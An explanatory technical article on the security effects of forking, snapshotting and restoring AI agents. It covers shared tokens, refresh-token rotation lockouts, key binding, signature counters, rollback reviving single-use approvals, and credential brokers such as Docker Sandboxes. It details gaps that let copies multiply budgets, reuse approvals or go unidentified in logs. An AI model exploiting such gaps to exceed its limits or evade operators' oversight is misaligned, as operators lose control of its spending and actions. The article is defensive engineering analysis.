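Since all three copies of the coding agent look the same in GitHub's token data, the owner needs other evidence to find out which one pushed bad code. Network addresses may distinguish copies on different machines, unless the copies reach the internet through a shared gateway. The operator's record of when each copy ran `git push` is more useful, provided the copies can't edit it.

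A label in each request can also help tell copies apart. In March 2026, Claude Code began sending its session ID in a header on API requests so that a proxy can group them by session, according to *Claude Code Changelog* (2026). This would separate conversation forks but not filesystem or full-memory forks, which start with the same session ID. The header also can't authenticate a session, because any program can write any session ID into it.

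Revocation has the same limitation, because a service revokes a token rather than a running program. Anthropic's *How do I log out of all active sessions* explains that people who log in to Claude Code with a Claude account can delete its authorization token on a settings page. If three forks have that token, deleting it should log out all three. To stop only one, the operator has to shut down its machine or cut off its network, which requires knowing which fork is at fault and controlling the machine it runs on.

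Revocation can also take effect late. Some services check only an access token's signature and expiry time, not whether it has been revoked. Every fork can keep using a revoked token with these services until the token expires.

### Limits and theft

Suppose a service allows 6,000 requests an hour for each token. Three copies using the same token share that allowance, so one copy stuck in a loop can use all of it and leave the other two getting errors. Similarly, if a service locks an account after several failed logins, one copy's failed logins can lock out the others.

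A limit that the agent keeps in its own state works the opposite way, because each copy gets its own counter. If the agent has a budget *B* and has spent *u* before the copy, then *n* running copies can spend a total of

*u* + *n*(*B* − *u*)

If an agent with a $100 budget is forked into three copies after spending $40, each copy can spend the remaining $60, bringing the total to $40 + 3 × $60 = $220. Each copy's records would show that it stayed within $100. The operator can avoid this by dividing the remaining $60 among the copies or by keeping the spending counter outside them.

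More copies also give a thief more places to steal the credential from. If each copy leaks it with probability *p*, and the leaks are independent, at least one copy leaks it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of copies. With *p* at 2%, this is about 6% for three copies and 87% for a hundred copies, the most that E2B will start in one call. The copies run the same software and may read the same malicious web page, so real leaks aren't independent and the true increase is probably smaller.

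If a token is stolen from one copy, every copy that shares it is exposed, and the operator can't tell from the token which copy it came from. Forking also makes theft harder to notice. A token that appears at a second network address would normally look suspicious, but an operator who forks agents every day will see this routinely.

### How refresh tokens lock out both copies

OAuth is a standard that lets a user give a program access to an account without sharing the password. After the user approves, an authorization server issues an access token, which usually expires fairly soon. It often also issues a refresh token, which the program can use to get new access tokens.

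An attacker with a stolen refresh token can use it to keep getting new access tokens. RFC 9700 (2025), the current OAuth security guidance from the internet standards body IETF, requires servers to protect the refresh tokens of public clients. These are programs with no credentials of their own to authenticate with, such as an app on a laptop. The server must either tie the refresh token to a key or use rotation, which means issuing a new refresh token at every exchange and cancelling the old one.

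With rotation, two forks of one agent can lock each other out:

1. The operator copies the agent. Forks A and B both have access token *T*₀ and refresh token *R*₀.
2. *T*₀ expires. Fork A sends *R*₀ and receives *T*₁ and *R*₁. The server cancels *R*₀ but keeps a record that both refresh tokens belong to the same login.
3. Fork B also needs a new access token, so it sends *R*₀.
4. The server recognises a used token, refuses the request and revokes *R*₁.
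5. Fork A continues until *T*₁ expires. It then sends *R*₁, which the server refuses.

Both forks now need someone to log in again. The server can't determine whether the second request came from a thief or from the legitimate program, so it stops both. The IETF accepts this inconvenience, which is small for a person at a keyboard, but an agent working overnight would stop until somebody noticed.

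The timing makes the fault confusing. Fork B fails first, although fork A's earlier request triggered the problem. Fork A may fail an hour later, when nothing unusual is happening. Full-memory forks are especially likely to collide because their copies of the access token expire at the same moment.

An agent that was never copied can also trigger the alarm. If the network drops the server's reply in step 2, the agent never receives *R*₁ and will probably send *R*₀ again. Some servers therefore accept a used token for a short grace period. A thief who sends the token during that period also gets through, so a longer grace period reduces false alarms but weakens detection.

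The server's own software can also fail to enforce single use. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-CGR7Y3J8 · supabase/auth* describes this fault in the login software of Supabase, a database platform. The fault affected authorization codes, the one-time values that a program exchanges for its first tokens. The server looked up a code without locking its record, then deleted the record. Two simultaneous requests could both find the code before either deleted it. The second deletion removed nothing, but the database still reported success, so both requests received tokens.

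An attacker would need a valid code and the program's other login details to exploit this fault. Two forks that resumed in the middle of a login would have both. A similar fault in refresh token rotation would let both forks continue with separate refresh tokens, and the server would never flag the reuse.

### Coding agents that logged each other out

Users of several coding agents have run into this with ordinary parallel sessions. Users of OpenAI's Codex kept reporting a message that their refresh token "was already used" and that they should log in again, according to *Fixed a hole in token refresh logic for app server (#11802)*, a change to the Codex code. An earlier fix had made Codex reload the saved login from disk before refreshing, and use the new tokens if another Codex process had already updated the file. #11802 closed two gaps in this logic.

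In *Maintain Codex account auth in CI/CD (advanced)*, OpenAI tells developers who run Codex on automated build machines not to share one login file, `auth.json`, between concurrent jobs or machines. Each file should serve one machine, or one series of jobs that run in turn. OpenAI says a login may stop working because, among other reasons, another job rotated the token first or someone restored an old copy of the file. Restoring an old copy can cause this even when only one agent is running, for example after a rollback.

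Claude Code had a similar fault. According to Anthropic's *Changelog*, a release on March 20, 2026 fixed a bug that made several concurrent sessions need repeated logins after one of them refreshed its token. The one-line entry doesn't give the cause, but the symptoms fit token rotation.

The evidence about Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, is weaker. In *OAuth MCPs still require daily re-auth on 3.3.30*, a forum report from May 2026, a user says that after they opened about four windows, at least one connection to an outside tool needed a new login within a day. The user blames the lack of a shared token store between windows, but also suspects that Cursor doesn't use its refresh tokens at all, which would cause daily logins even with one window open.

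*The Rotating Token Race* describes the problem on SAM, a platform that runs agents from several companies. The author is a bot, also called SAM, that writes the platform's development journal. The platform stores each user's refresh token, and two Codex sessions on one project share that token, so both periodically try to refresh the same login.

None of these accounts mentions a stolen token, and most describe separate sessions under one login rather than forks of a saved agent. They are best read as product faults. But they show that programs sharing a refresh token interfere with each other in normal use, and that the user often sees only a request to log in again. People who see this every week will learn to log in without suspecting theft, much as they learn to accept changed SSH host keys.

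The usual fix is for the processes to coordinate through the file that holds the login. Clawdbot, another agent program, can reuse Claude Code's login. It locks the file before refreshing the tokens, so only one process can refresh them at a time, and writes the new tokens back to Claude Code's storage so that both programs keep access, as Paclt describes in *fix(auth): enable OAuth refresh for Claude CLI credentials*.

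This works for conversation forks on one machine because they read the same file. Filesystem and full-memory forks each have their own copy. Fork B can lock and reload its copy repeatedly and will still read *R*₀, because fork A saved *R*₁ on a different disk. For the same reason, the Codex fix wouldn't help these forks.

OpenAI recommends API keys for most automated jobs. These keys don't normally rotate, so forks that share one don't lock each other out. But without rotation, there are no old keys whose reuse could warn the operator that someone else is using the credential.

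### Tokens tied to a private key

The other option in RFC 9700 is to tie a token to a private key. OAuth has two standard ways to do this.

Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define the first. The program creates a key pair and signs a short message, called a proof, when it asks for a token. The authorization server ties the token to the public key. Each later request needs a new proof that contains the following:

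- the type of request and the web address it is for
- the time when the program created the proof
- an ID that the program uses only once
- a hash of the access token

The receiving server checks the signature and confirms that the key is the one tied to the token.

The second way is mutual TLS, in which the server and the program each prove that they have their own private key. In an ordinary TLS connection, only the server does this. The authorization server stores a fingerprint of the program's public key with the token. When the program uses the token, the receiving server checks that the fingerprint matches the key used on the current connection.

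Neither method distinguishes between two forks that both have the private key. The IETF warns that these methods don't protect against an attacker who has both the token and the key.

The one-time ID in a DPoP proof doesn't identify the sender either. Each fork picks its IDs at random, so the server normally receives a new ID with every request, whichever fork sent it. However, full-memory forks that also share the state of a random number generator might pick the same ID, and a server that stores past IDs would then reject the second request as a replay. Fett and colleagues note that this check isn't always practical, for example when several servers handle one address and don't share their records.

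A DPoP server can also require each proof to include a recent value that the server supplied. This prevents someone from signing proofs in advance and using them later on another machine. But both forks can request the current value, and the standard allows a program to use the same value several times.

Tying refresh tokens to a key may make forks harder to detect. RFC 9700 requires a server only to tie refresh tokens to a key or to rotate them, so a server that does the first doesn't have to do the second. Two forks with the same key could then both keep refreshing for as long as the login lasts. They wouldn't lock each other out, but the server couldn't detect the fork from a reused token.

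The result is different if the snapshot can't copy the key. Some security chips sign data on request but never release the private key. If the original's key is in a chip on its own machine, a fork on another machine has the token but can't make the signatures needed to use it, so its requests fail.

A fork on the same machine may be able to get signatures from the same security chip. Fett and colleagues describe a similarly placed attacker who runs code inside the program and can't extract the key but can create new proofs while the program is online. Virtual machines need particular care because their security chip is often software on the host, and a snapshot may include the chip's state.

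| Where the private key is | Can the fork use the token? | Can the service tell the copies apart by the key? |
|---|---|---|
| No key (bearer token) | Yes | No |
| In copied files or memory | Yes | No |
| In a chip that only the original can reach | No | Yes, because only the original can sign |
| In a chip or signing service that both can reach | Yes, while it is available | No, although the signing service might |

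### Counting signatures

Some login systems use a counter to try to detect copied keys. In WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys and physical security keys, the device that holds the key increases the counter at each login and includes the new value in its signed reply. The website stores the last value it received.

According to W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), a website should suspect a problem if the signature counter sent with a login is not higher than the stored one, unless both are zero. The device may have been cloned, it may be faulty, or the website may have processed two logins in the wrong order. W3C adds that a mismatch doesn't show whether the clone or the original made the current login.

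Suppose the counter stands at 40 when someone clones the device, and that the website rejects bad values but does nothing else:

| Who logs in | Value sent | Value stored beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41 | 40 | Accepted |
| Clone | 41 | 41 | Rejected |
| Clone, trying again | 42 | 41 | Accepted |
| Original | 42 | 42 | Rejected |
| Original, trying again | 43 | 42 | Accepted |

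The two can continue like this indefinitely, with each rejection looking like a temporary error. Adam Langley, who contributed to the WebAuthn standard, therefore argues in *Signature counters* (2023), a post on his blog ImperialViolet, that the counter is pointless unless a website responds to a mismatch by locking the account and investigating. He says the sites he has seen checking the counter treat a mismatch as a temporary error, and he has never heard of a counter detecting an attack.

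In a discussion of the draft standard, Langley (2017) called the counter an unreliable and noisy signal and wanted to remove it. He also objected that websites could compare counter values to recognise the same user. The counter stayed in the standard, but a device may leave it at zero.

Many passkeys now leave the signature counter at zero. Apple, Google and others copy passkeys between a user's devices, and ImperialViolet explains that synced passkeys never use counters because all the devices would have to agree on the current value. *Passkey has a theft detection feature*, a blog post that favors the counter, accuses Apple, Google and Microsoft of breaking it. This fairly describes the effect, though the standard permits a counter that stays at zero. By 2026, contributors to the standard, including Matthew Miller, were discussing whether simulated devices used for testing should also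 stop increasing the counter, since real ones often don't increase it.

Langley considers cloning a security key far-fetched, since an attacker would probably need to take the device and spend a long time extracting the key. That argument doesn't apply to software agents, which an operator can copy with one command. His point about how websites respond is still relevant, because a service that found two agents using one key would have to decide whether to suspend the account or let the agents try again. Legitimate forks would trigger that decision far more often than theft would.

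### Copies that these checks miss

With both signature counters and refresh token rotation, the service compares a value stored by the copy with its own record. This detects duplication only if the value has changed since the snapshot and a copy then presents the old one.

If the original stops at the moment of copying and only the fork continues, the service's records show one unbroken history. This is what an operator wants when moving an agent to another machine. A thief who starts a stolen snapshot after the operator has shut down the original gets the same result, unless the original refreshed its token after the snapshot. In that case, the thief's refresh token is out of date, and the service detects the reuse the first time the thief tries it.

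Copies can also run for a long time before any check happens. According to OpenAI, Codex refreshes its login when the last refresh is more than about eight days old, or earlier if the service rejects a request. Two forks made just after a refresh could both use the same access token for about a week. An operator who deletes the extra forks each evening might never see a warning.

The GitHub token in the running example is a fixed bearer token with no counter or rotation. GitHub may notice unusual activity, such as requests from several countries within a minute, but the token has no changing value for GitHub to compare across requests.

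## Can restoring an earlier state revive a permission already used?

Restoring an earlier state can revive a used permission if the service that accepts the permission keeps no record of its use. The rollback gives the permission back to the agent but doesn't undo what the agent already did with it.

Suppose the coding agent needs a maintainer's approval, in the form of a single-use token, to publish a release. The operator takes a snapshot after the agent receives the token. The agent then publishes version 2.0, something crashes, and the operator restores the snapshot.

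| Moment | Agent's state | Outside world |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Token unused | Version 2.0 not published |
| After publishing | Token spent | Version 2.0 public |
| After the rollback | Token unused | Version 2.0 public |

The last row combines two states that never existed together before the rollback. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general property of agent rollback, because a snapshot doesn't include outside services. If the agent tracks a budget in its own state, the rollback also restores what it had spent since the snapshot.

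### How this differs from two running copies

If two copies of an agent share a permission, the operator can shut one down or make them take turns. Neither measure prevents reuse after a rollback, because only one agent is running and its two uses of the permission already come one after the other.

Software can block a second use of an approval after a run has finished, yet fail to block it when several processes resume the run at once. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested LangGraph, a framework for building agents that saves their progress between steps. Khan paused a run until a person approved the next step, then had several processes continue it at once. Nearly every process that arrived before the step had finished carried out the approved action. When sixteen processes started together, one approval led to sixteen actions in each of ten repetitions. But when a second answer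 arrived after the run had finished, LangGraph ignored it.

LangGraph also repeated work with only one process running. Khan killed the process after LangGraph had saved a step's result, and the restarted run ran the step again, although LangGraph's documentation says that successful steps don't run again.

CrewAI, another framework, also repeated finished work after a restore. It rebuilt its own counter from the beginning, so the counter ended at the correct value and the repeat appeared only in Khan's separate count of outside actions.

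### The ACRFence experiments

In March 2026, Zheng, Yang and colleagues tested in *ACRFence* whether restoring an agent would lead to repeated transactions and reused approvals. They used Claude Code's built-in checkpoint function, running the tool on the open-weight model Qwen3-32B instead of Claude. They simulated a bank, a cloud provider and an approval service, and took each snapshot just before an irreversible action.

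The simulated bank detected duplicate transfers by their reference numbers. After a restore, the agent made the transfer again with a new reference number, and the bank treated it as a separate payment. All ten trials with a restore produced duplicate transactions, and none of the ten without one did.

The approval service issued single-use tokens. When it checked only a token's signature, it accepted a used token in two out of two attempts. It rejected every reuse when it also kept a list of used tokens.

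These samples are small, and if the trials were independent, ten out of ten would still be consistent with a true rate of about 75%. Sample size matters less for the token test, because a service that checks only the signature will accept a valid token every time. But neither test shows how many real services work this way. In the ten trials without a restore, the model didn't repeat payments spontaneously, but those trials didn't test what it would do after a crash that left its memory intact.

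Zheng and colleagues also found reports of problems with the side effects of tool calls in 12 agent frameworks, including repeated calls and external data that a rewind left out of date. Some of the reports concern ordinary repeated calls, so the reports as a whole don't show how often restores cause these problems.

Wu and colleagues examined 1,735 runs of benchmark tasks on five systems. In 40 runs (2.3%), a rollback erased the agent's record of an outside action but not the action's effect. Few of the tasks involved lasting actions on outside services, so the rate could be much higher for agents that make payments or send messages.

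### Why ordinary retry protection can fail

If a program sends a payment request and gets no reply, it can't determine whether the payment went through. Many services therefore accept an idempotency key, a unique value that the program sends with the request and every retry. The service stores the key with the result. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the stored result without making another payment.

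An ordinary retry resends a saved request, but a restored agent may not have one because it wrote the original after the snapshot. The language model then writes a new request, possibly with a different key. Setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always chooses the most likely next word, doesn't guarantee the same output. Zheng and colleagues point out that rounding differences in graphics processors can still change it.

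The language model is only part of the cause, because a conventional program that picked a random key after the snapshot would probably pick a different one after the restore. Rolling back the full memory might accidentally prevent the duplicate if the random number generator produced the original key again. Refreshing the generator is still right, but it removes this protection.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested retries by agents that kept their memory. The simulated services sometimes lost replies, delayed requests or delivered them twice. The duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4% when a key was offered for every action that could cause a duplicate. In tests with delayed requests, none of 432 retries with the original key produced a duplicate, while both retries with a new key did.

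The strongest models in Li's tests almost never repeated an action when only the reply was lost (0.5% of cases), because they usually checked whether the first attempt had worked. A restored agent may not check, since it doesn't remember a first attempt.

Li suggests that the software around the model should assign one key to each intended action and override any new key the model supplies. For this to work after a rollback, the software must store the key outside the restored state or derive it from something that doesn't change, such as an invoice number. If the model then changes the amount, a payment processor such as Stripe rejects the request because the key belongs to a payment with different details.

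Changing when the agent saves its progress doesn't solve the problem. If it acts and then saves, a crash in between leaves no record of the action, so the restored agent may repeat it. If it saves first, the restored agent may skip an action it never took. Wu and colleagues caused a failure between the two steps in 96 workflows. Acting first led to an error in 90 of them, and saving first led to an error in 93. These rates apply only to failures at that point, which may be rare in normal use.

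### When the service is rolled back

A service's record of used tokens protects against reuse only if nobody rolls back the service as well. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2024 bug report about Vault, HashiCorp's software for storing secrets and issuing tokens. Someone had used a single-use token to take a snapshot of Vault's database. When they restored the snapshot, the token reappeared and they couldn't revoke it.

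The snapshot probably recorded the token before Vault had finished marking it as used. Restoring a snapshot overwrites Vault's current state, according to HashiCorp, so any later record of the token's use would disappear.

Zheng and colleagues present the report as evidence that permissions come back in production systems. It shows a token returning, but they don't say whether Vault would have accepted it again. HashiCorp may also have since fixed the fault, so the report isn't good evidence about current versions.

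Restoring Vault can also remove permissions that are still in use. *What is a snapshot*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, describes starting a second Vault from an old snapshot. The second Vault hasn't received the latest renewals, so it may treat a working database password as expired and delete it from the database. The thread therefore recommends blocking a restored Vault's outbound network access.

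### Defences outside the restored state

Ding and colleagues argue that a rollback should never increase an agent's authority. For a single-use permission, the most direct way to ensure this is for the service to record when the permission is used. The service must check the token and mark it as used in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two simultaneous requests could both pass, as in the Supabase login fault. If tokens expire, the service can delete each record once its token has expired.

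A service can't mark an approval as used if it never receives the approval. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, a LangGraph agent recorded a user's approval in its own state and then paid an invoice. After a failure and a restore, it paid the invoice again under the same approval. The payment service had never received the approval, so it treated the two payments as separate.

Tying a permission to one specific action limits the damage if the permission is revived. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a manager approves deleting one customer's data, and after a rollback someone reuses the approval to delete another customer's. If the approval token named the customer and the service checked the name, the revived token could only repeat the original deletion. A revived payment token could still cause harm, though, by repeating the original payment.

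Another defence is a monotonic counter, a number that can only increase, stored where a rollback can't change it. Each snapshot records the counter's value. When someone restores a snapshot, the software compares the recorded value with the current one and refuses to continue if the recorded value is lower. If the counter was at 7 when the operator took the snapshot and rose to 8 when the agent used its approval, the software would reject the snapshot.

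The idea of checking a snapshot against a counter comes from work on programs that run in secure hardware, including Memoir (2011) and ROTE (2017). That work treats restoring old state as an attack, but agent operators often do it deliberately, and refusing every old snapshot would make rollback useless. An agent system could instead treat a mismatch as a warning and check with outside services before letting the agent use any single-use permission, because the counter alone can't show which permissions the agent has already used.

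Short expiry times help when the restore happens much later. If an approval lasts five minutes, a rollback the next day won't revive it, provided the service checks the expiry time against its own clock. But an automatic restore may happen seconds after a crash, before the approval has expired.

### Replay or fork

Zheng and colleagues propose placing a program, also called ACRFence, between the agent and its tools. It would record every irreversible call and its result. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new call with this record. It would ignore details that normally change, such as times and request IDs, and look at those that show intent, such as the amount and recipient. ACRFence would then do one of three things:

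- If the call has the same purpose as an earlier one, return the recorded result without repeating the action.
- If the call is different, block it, show the agent the earlier call and require an explicit fork before continuing.
- If the call reuses a spent credential, tell the agent before it sends the call.

They did not implement this proposal, so their experiments show the failures but do not test the defence. They acknowledge that the second model could misclassify a call and that an attacker could deceive it.

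Khan proves that if an accidental repeat and a deliberate request to act again look exactly alike, no software can always treat both correctly, even with a better model. If a user rolls the agent back and then wants to pay Bob another $500, ACRFence would probably return the old receipt. The request needs an explicit marker showing that the second payment is intentional.

Khan has since released REMIT, an add-on for LangGraph that provides the same kind of defence. It lets a request carry such a marker, and an optional setting makes each process claim an approval in a shared database before acting on it. In all ten test runs on each of two databases, one process succeeded and the others were refused.

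Those tests involved simultaneous processes, so they are weaker evidence about rollback. The setting is off by default because LangGraph uses the same operation to inspect a paused run and to continue it, so inspecting the run could use up the approval. REMIT also can't control an outside payment service, for which Khan still recommends idempotency keys.

A later paper by ACRFence's lead author, *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026), instead uses a trusted runtime whose record the agent can't change. The record links each tool call to the action it refers to, so the runtime doesn't have to infer the action from the wording.

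In one example, an agent is buying one laptop for a school. The agent gets approval and authorizes payment to one supplier. It then returns to a snapshot from before the approval to consider another supplier. When the agent asks for approval again, the runtime reuses the earlier authorization. The runtime also refuses to authorize a payment to the second supplier, because the school's policy allows only one payment.

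They prove that the correct decision can depend on these links even when the calls and authorizations are otherwise the same. This counts against ACRFence's plan to have a model infer the links from the calls. They have published the checking software, machine-checked proofs and tests. Every tool call must go through the runtime, which must be given the possible calls and their order in advance. The approach therefore seems better suited to a purchasing process than to open-ended coding.

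*AgentRewind* (2026) addresses the agent's loss of memory more directly, by restoring earlier tool results from a log and adding the agent's own notes about the attempt it abandoned. A note that a payment had gone through could prevent a second payment, but the agent might not write the note or might ignore it.

Safe reuse of recorded results also depends on where the restored history ends. *Replay Is a Family of Assertions* (Nakajima, 2026) examined 317,296 possible stopping points in 5,540 agent logs. About 38% were safe only if the runtime reused a recorded result instead of requesting it again. Another 11% fell in the middle of a request to a model, so the log didn't contain enough to continue safely. None of the 121 actual forks in the logs crossed an outside action. In a separate test that did cross one, Nakajima's software returned the recorded result without making a second call.

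## Can secrets be kept out of the copy?

Operators can keep most long-lived secrets out of a snapshot, but the forks can often still use them. An agent can start without a secret and fetch it later, a separate device or service can hold a private key and sign on request, or a credential broker can hold the secret and add it to the agent's outgoing requests.

### Fetching secrets after start

If a program fetches its password when it starts, an image saved before then doesn't contain the password. This suits templates, because each machine started from one can fetch its own secrets.

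Keeping secrets out of the copy is much harder when the agent being forked is already running, because the secrets may already be in its memory, files or transcript. The program can fetch a secret each time it is needed and discard it after use, which shortens the exposure, but the discarded secret can stay in memory unless something wipes it before the snapshot.

The program also has to prove that it may fetch the secret. If the proof is a password in the image, every copy can fetch whatever the original could, so it is better for the host to supply the proof. According to Cursor's *Secrets & Network*, a Cursor cloud agent can request a short-lived token signed by Cursor through a local socket (a connection to another program on the machine), then present it to AWS, Google Cloud or another service that accepts it.

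A fork made before that request has no token to copy, and a fork made afterwards has one that soon expires. Either fork can presumably request a new token. The outside service can then tell the forks apart only if Cursor puts a different name in each fork's tokens.

Some secrets, such as a password for downloading private packages, are needed only during setup. Cursor can give these to the image build without giving them to the running agent. The developer makes the secret available to a single build command, so the secret stays out of the image unless that command writes it to a file.

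### Keeping private keys elsewhere

A hardware security module (HSM) is a device that stores private keys and signs data on request without releasing the keys. Cursor says its cloud agents sign every commit with a key protected by an HSM, and GitHub marks these commits as "Verified". A snapshot of the agent may include finished signatures but not the private key. But if three forks sign with the same key, all their commits get the same mark, so the mark doesn't show which fork made each commit.

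Software can do the same job. An SSH agent (unrelated to AI agents) is a program that holds a user's SSH keys and signs data for other programs. Docker Sandboxes, which runs each coding agent in its own small virtual machine, connects the user's SSH agent to that machine by default. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, the private keys stay on the host, but any process in the sandbox can request a signature.

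This is still much better than copying a key file, because the operator can turn off the connection and the fork can then no longer sign anything.

Signing on request doesn't help with bearer tokens, because the sender has to transmit the whole token. The coding agent could push code over SSH with a key held on the host, but it would still need its GitHub token to open a pull request through GitHub's API.

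### How a credential broker handles a request

A credential broker can protect bearer tokens too. It runs outside the agent's environment, holds the real secrets and adds them to permitted requests. In Docker Sandboxes, the broker is a proxy on the host that forwards the sandbox's network traffic.

Suppose the coding agent opens a pull request with `gh`, GitHub's command-line program. Docker's *Architecture* and Docker's *Manage credentials* describe how the request reaches GitHub:

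1. `gh` finds a placeholder, such as `proxy-managed`, instead of the token and puts it in the request's `Authorization` header.
2. The request leaves the virtual machine and reaches the proxy.
3. The proxy checks whether the network policy allows requests to `api.github.com`.
4. The proxy looks up the GitHub credential. One that the user assigned to this sandbox takes precedence over one for all sandboxes.
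5. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request.
6. GitHub's response returns through the proxy.

The request is encrypted, so the proxy has to decrypt it before changing the header. It can do this because the sandbox trusts certificates that the proxy issues, as Docker explains. The proxy then encrypts the request again and sends it on.

The proxy can also wait to fetch the token until it needs it. In Docker's *Authenticate command-line tools*, the user gives Docker a command that prints the token, or a reference to an entry in 1Password or AWS Secrets Manager. Docker keeps the fetched value for 55 minutes by default, or fetches it again for every use if the user prefers. Docker fetches and stores the value on the host, so a snapshot of the sandbox doesn't include the stored value.

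Brokers also make old snapshots easier to use. A snapshot from last month contains only the placeholder, so a fork started from it uses whichever token the host has now. If the broker also manages an OAuth login, the forks don't have separate copies of a refresh token, and they shouldn't lock each other out as the parallel Codex sessions did.

Docker states that credential values "never enter the VM". In *Let's protect Mini Me, part 2* (k33g, 2026), a developer tried this with an API key for Context7, a documentation service. The agent could display only a placeholder for the key, and its requests to Context7 still worked. This confirms that the feature works in normal use, but the developer didn't try to break it.

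wal.sh's *Agent Sandbox Architectures*, on a personal site, says instead that Docker puts the real secret in the sandbox's environment. That contradicts Docker's current documentation. The author had installed version 0.30.0, so the statement may be out of date.

The same article ranks sandboxes by what an attacker who takes one over can steal. A long-lived key is worst, a token that soon expires is better, and a placeholder is best because it is useless outside the sandbox. This ranking is sensible for theft, but a fork starts in another sandbox, where the placeholder may work just as well.

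### What a snapshot still contains

| Method | In memory | On disk | In the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch after start | The real secret, once fetched | The real secret, if a program saved it | The real secret, if a command printed it |
| Key in an HSM or signing service | Public key, signatures and a connection to the signer | Public key and settings | Signatures, if a command printed them |
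| Credential broker | Placeholder, and sometimes a token for the broker | The same, if a program saved them | Placeholder, plus any secret that a service returned |

The last row applies only if the snapshot excludes the broker, and whether it does depends on the product. *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), a comparison that Kudelski Security published in November, covers Docker Sandboxes, nono, Microsandbox and OpenShell. OpenShell and nono are useful contrasts with Docker on this point.

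According to *Sandbox Providers*, from the documentation for NVIDIA's OpenShell sandbox software, a supervisor program fetches the real secrets when the sandbox runs and keeps them in its own memory. It gives placeholders instead to the programs it starts, including the agent. But a full-memory snapshot of the whole sandbox would probably include the supervisor's memory, along with the secrets in it.

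According to Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026), nono, from nolabs, uses the host's operating system kernel to confine the agent without needing a separate virtual machine. If an operator snapshots the entire machine while nono's proxy is running, the copy includes the proxy and any secrets in its memory. The same would be true of Docker's proxy if someone snapshotted the host instead of the sandbox.

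### When forks can still use the secret

Keeping the GitHub token out of the snapshot doesn't by itself stop three forks from pushing code with it. Whether they can depends on how the broker recognises the sender of a request.

Some brokers require a token from the agent. In Nono's source code, published on Docs.rs, callers authenticate to the proxy with a session token. Infisical's *Agent Vault*, a broker still in preview, also gives each agent a session token, which expires and can be revoked by the operator.

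If the operator copies an agent along with its session token, the forks share that token as they would a GitHub token, and the broker records their requests under one session. A stolen session token is less useful than a stolen GitHub token, though, because it expires and works only through the broker.

A broker can instead recognise callers by something the host controls, such as a record of which sandbox each network connection belongs to. Docker's sandbox-specific credentials presumably work this way. Forks can't copy the host's record, but the host has to register each fork as a new caller. If two forks reach the broker through the same address and the broker can't otherwise tell them apart, it treats them as one caller.

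Docker makes a service credential available to all local sandboxes unless the user assigns it to one. If the operator saves the coding agent's sandbox as a template and starts three more from it, all three can use the shared GitHub token. GitHub's log still shows the same token hash for each.

The operator can assign a different GitHub token to each new sandbox to tell them apart in the log. But if someone later removes a sandbox's token, Docker uses the shared token instead, if there is one. An operator who removes a token to stop a misbehaving fork could therefore give it the shared one by mistake. Deleting the sandbox or blocking its network access would be safer.

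According to Docker's *Authenticate cloud agents*, credentials for its cloud sandboxes are available throughout the account by default, and OAuth credentials can't be limited to one sandbox. For custom secrets, the cloud proxy adds the real value to any request to the right host, even if the request contains no placeholder. A fork can therefore use a custom secret without having copied the secret or a placeholder.

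Docker's web launcher includes all of a user's custom secrets in each new sandbox, according to Docker. This is convenient for someone starting one agent, but it may give a new fork access that the original never had.

E2B stores a reference to the secret in the sandbox's network settings, and its proxy looks up the current value for each request. If a fork inherits those settings, it can use the secret too. LangChain's *Sandbox auth proxy* lets the developer choose more explicitly what a new sandbox can access in LangSmith, LangChain's own service. The developer can let the sandbox inherit the caller's permissions or list the permissions it should have.

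### Requests that a broker can't rewrite

Docker adds service credentials only to encrypted web requests sent through a proxy that the program must be set up to use. A second proxy catches other traffic and applies the network policy but doesn't add credentials, so a program that connects directly to a database with a password can't rely on this feature. Infisical says its broker also handles database and SSH connections.

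A web request can carry a secret in several places, and brokers differ in which ones they support:

- **Headers.** Docker's local custom secrets work only here.
- **The web address.** OpenShell also replaces placeholders in paths and query strings, according to NVIDIA's *Manage Providers*. Telegram bots need this because their token is part of the address.
- **The body.** Blaxel's *Proxy secrets injection*, a feature in public preview, can add fields to JSON data in the body. OpenShell doesn't change bodies or cookies.

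Letting the proxy insert a secret into more parts of a request also creates more ways to leak it. An August 2026 version of Docker's *Manage credentials* described a proxy that replaced a custom secret's placeholder anywhere in a request. If an agent with a custom secret for GitHub had pasted the placeholder into a public comment, the proxy would have put the real token in the comment. Docker now prevents this by replacing the placeholder only in chosen headers.

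A proxy can also miss a placeholder sent over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open for messages in both directions. A Discord bot sends its token in a message after the connection opens, so a proxy that changes only the opening request never replaces the placeholder, and Discord rejects the login.

Other programs need the secret for a calculation. Slack signs the messages it sends to an app, and the app checks the signature with a secret it shares with Slack. With a placeholder, the check would fail. A proposed change to OpenShell (laitingsheng, 2026) would therefore allow some real secrets into the program, where a full-memory fork would copy them. Some Slack software also checks that its token begins with `xoxb-` before making any request, but a placeholder with that prefix passes, so the real token can stay outside the program.

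### Secrets that enter the sandbox later

Services can send secrets back to the agent. For example, an error message may repeat the request's headers, including the token the broker added. For custom secrets, Docker's local proxy searches the response for the value and three common encodings of it, and masks any it finds. It blocks responses it can't check because they are incomplete or use an unsupported encoding.

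Docker warns that this filter can't guarantee secrecy. The filter doesn't inspect WebSocket messages and can miss a secret that a service has split between two fields. It runs only when the proxy has added a custom secret to the request. OpenShell doesn't change responses.

Docker's filter, like the one TanStack applies to its snapshots, can't detect a secret it has never stored, such as an access key that a cloud service creates at the agent's request.

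Logging in from inside the sandbox also adds new secrets. A website normally returns a session cookie after a login, and the browser needs to keep it. Docker warns that an agent's interactive login can write credentials to the sandbox's disk, and that templates and snapshots for moving a sandbox can include them. It tells users to sign out and remove these credentials before making a template or snapshot.

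According to Docker's *Use cloud sandboxes*, saving a cloud sandbox as a template captures only the disk by default, but the option `--capture-mode all` also captures the memory. With that option, removing the login file may not be enough, because a program that has already read the file could still have the token in memory.

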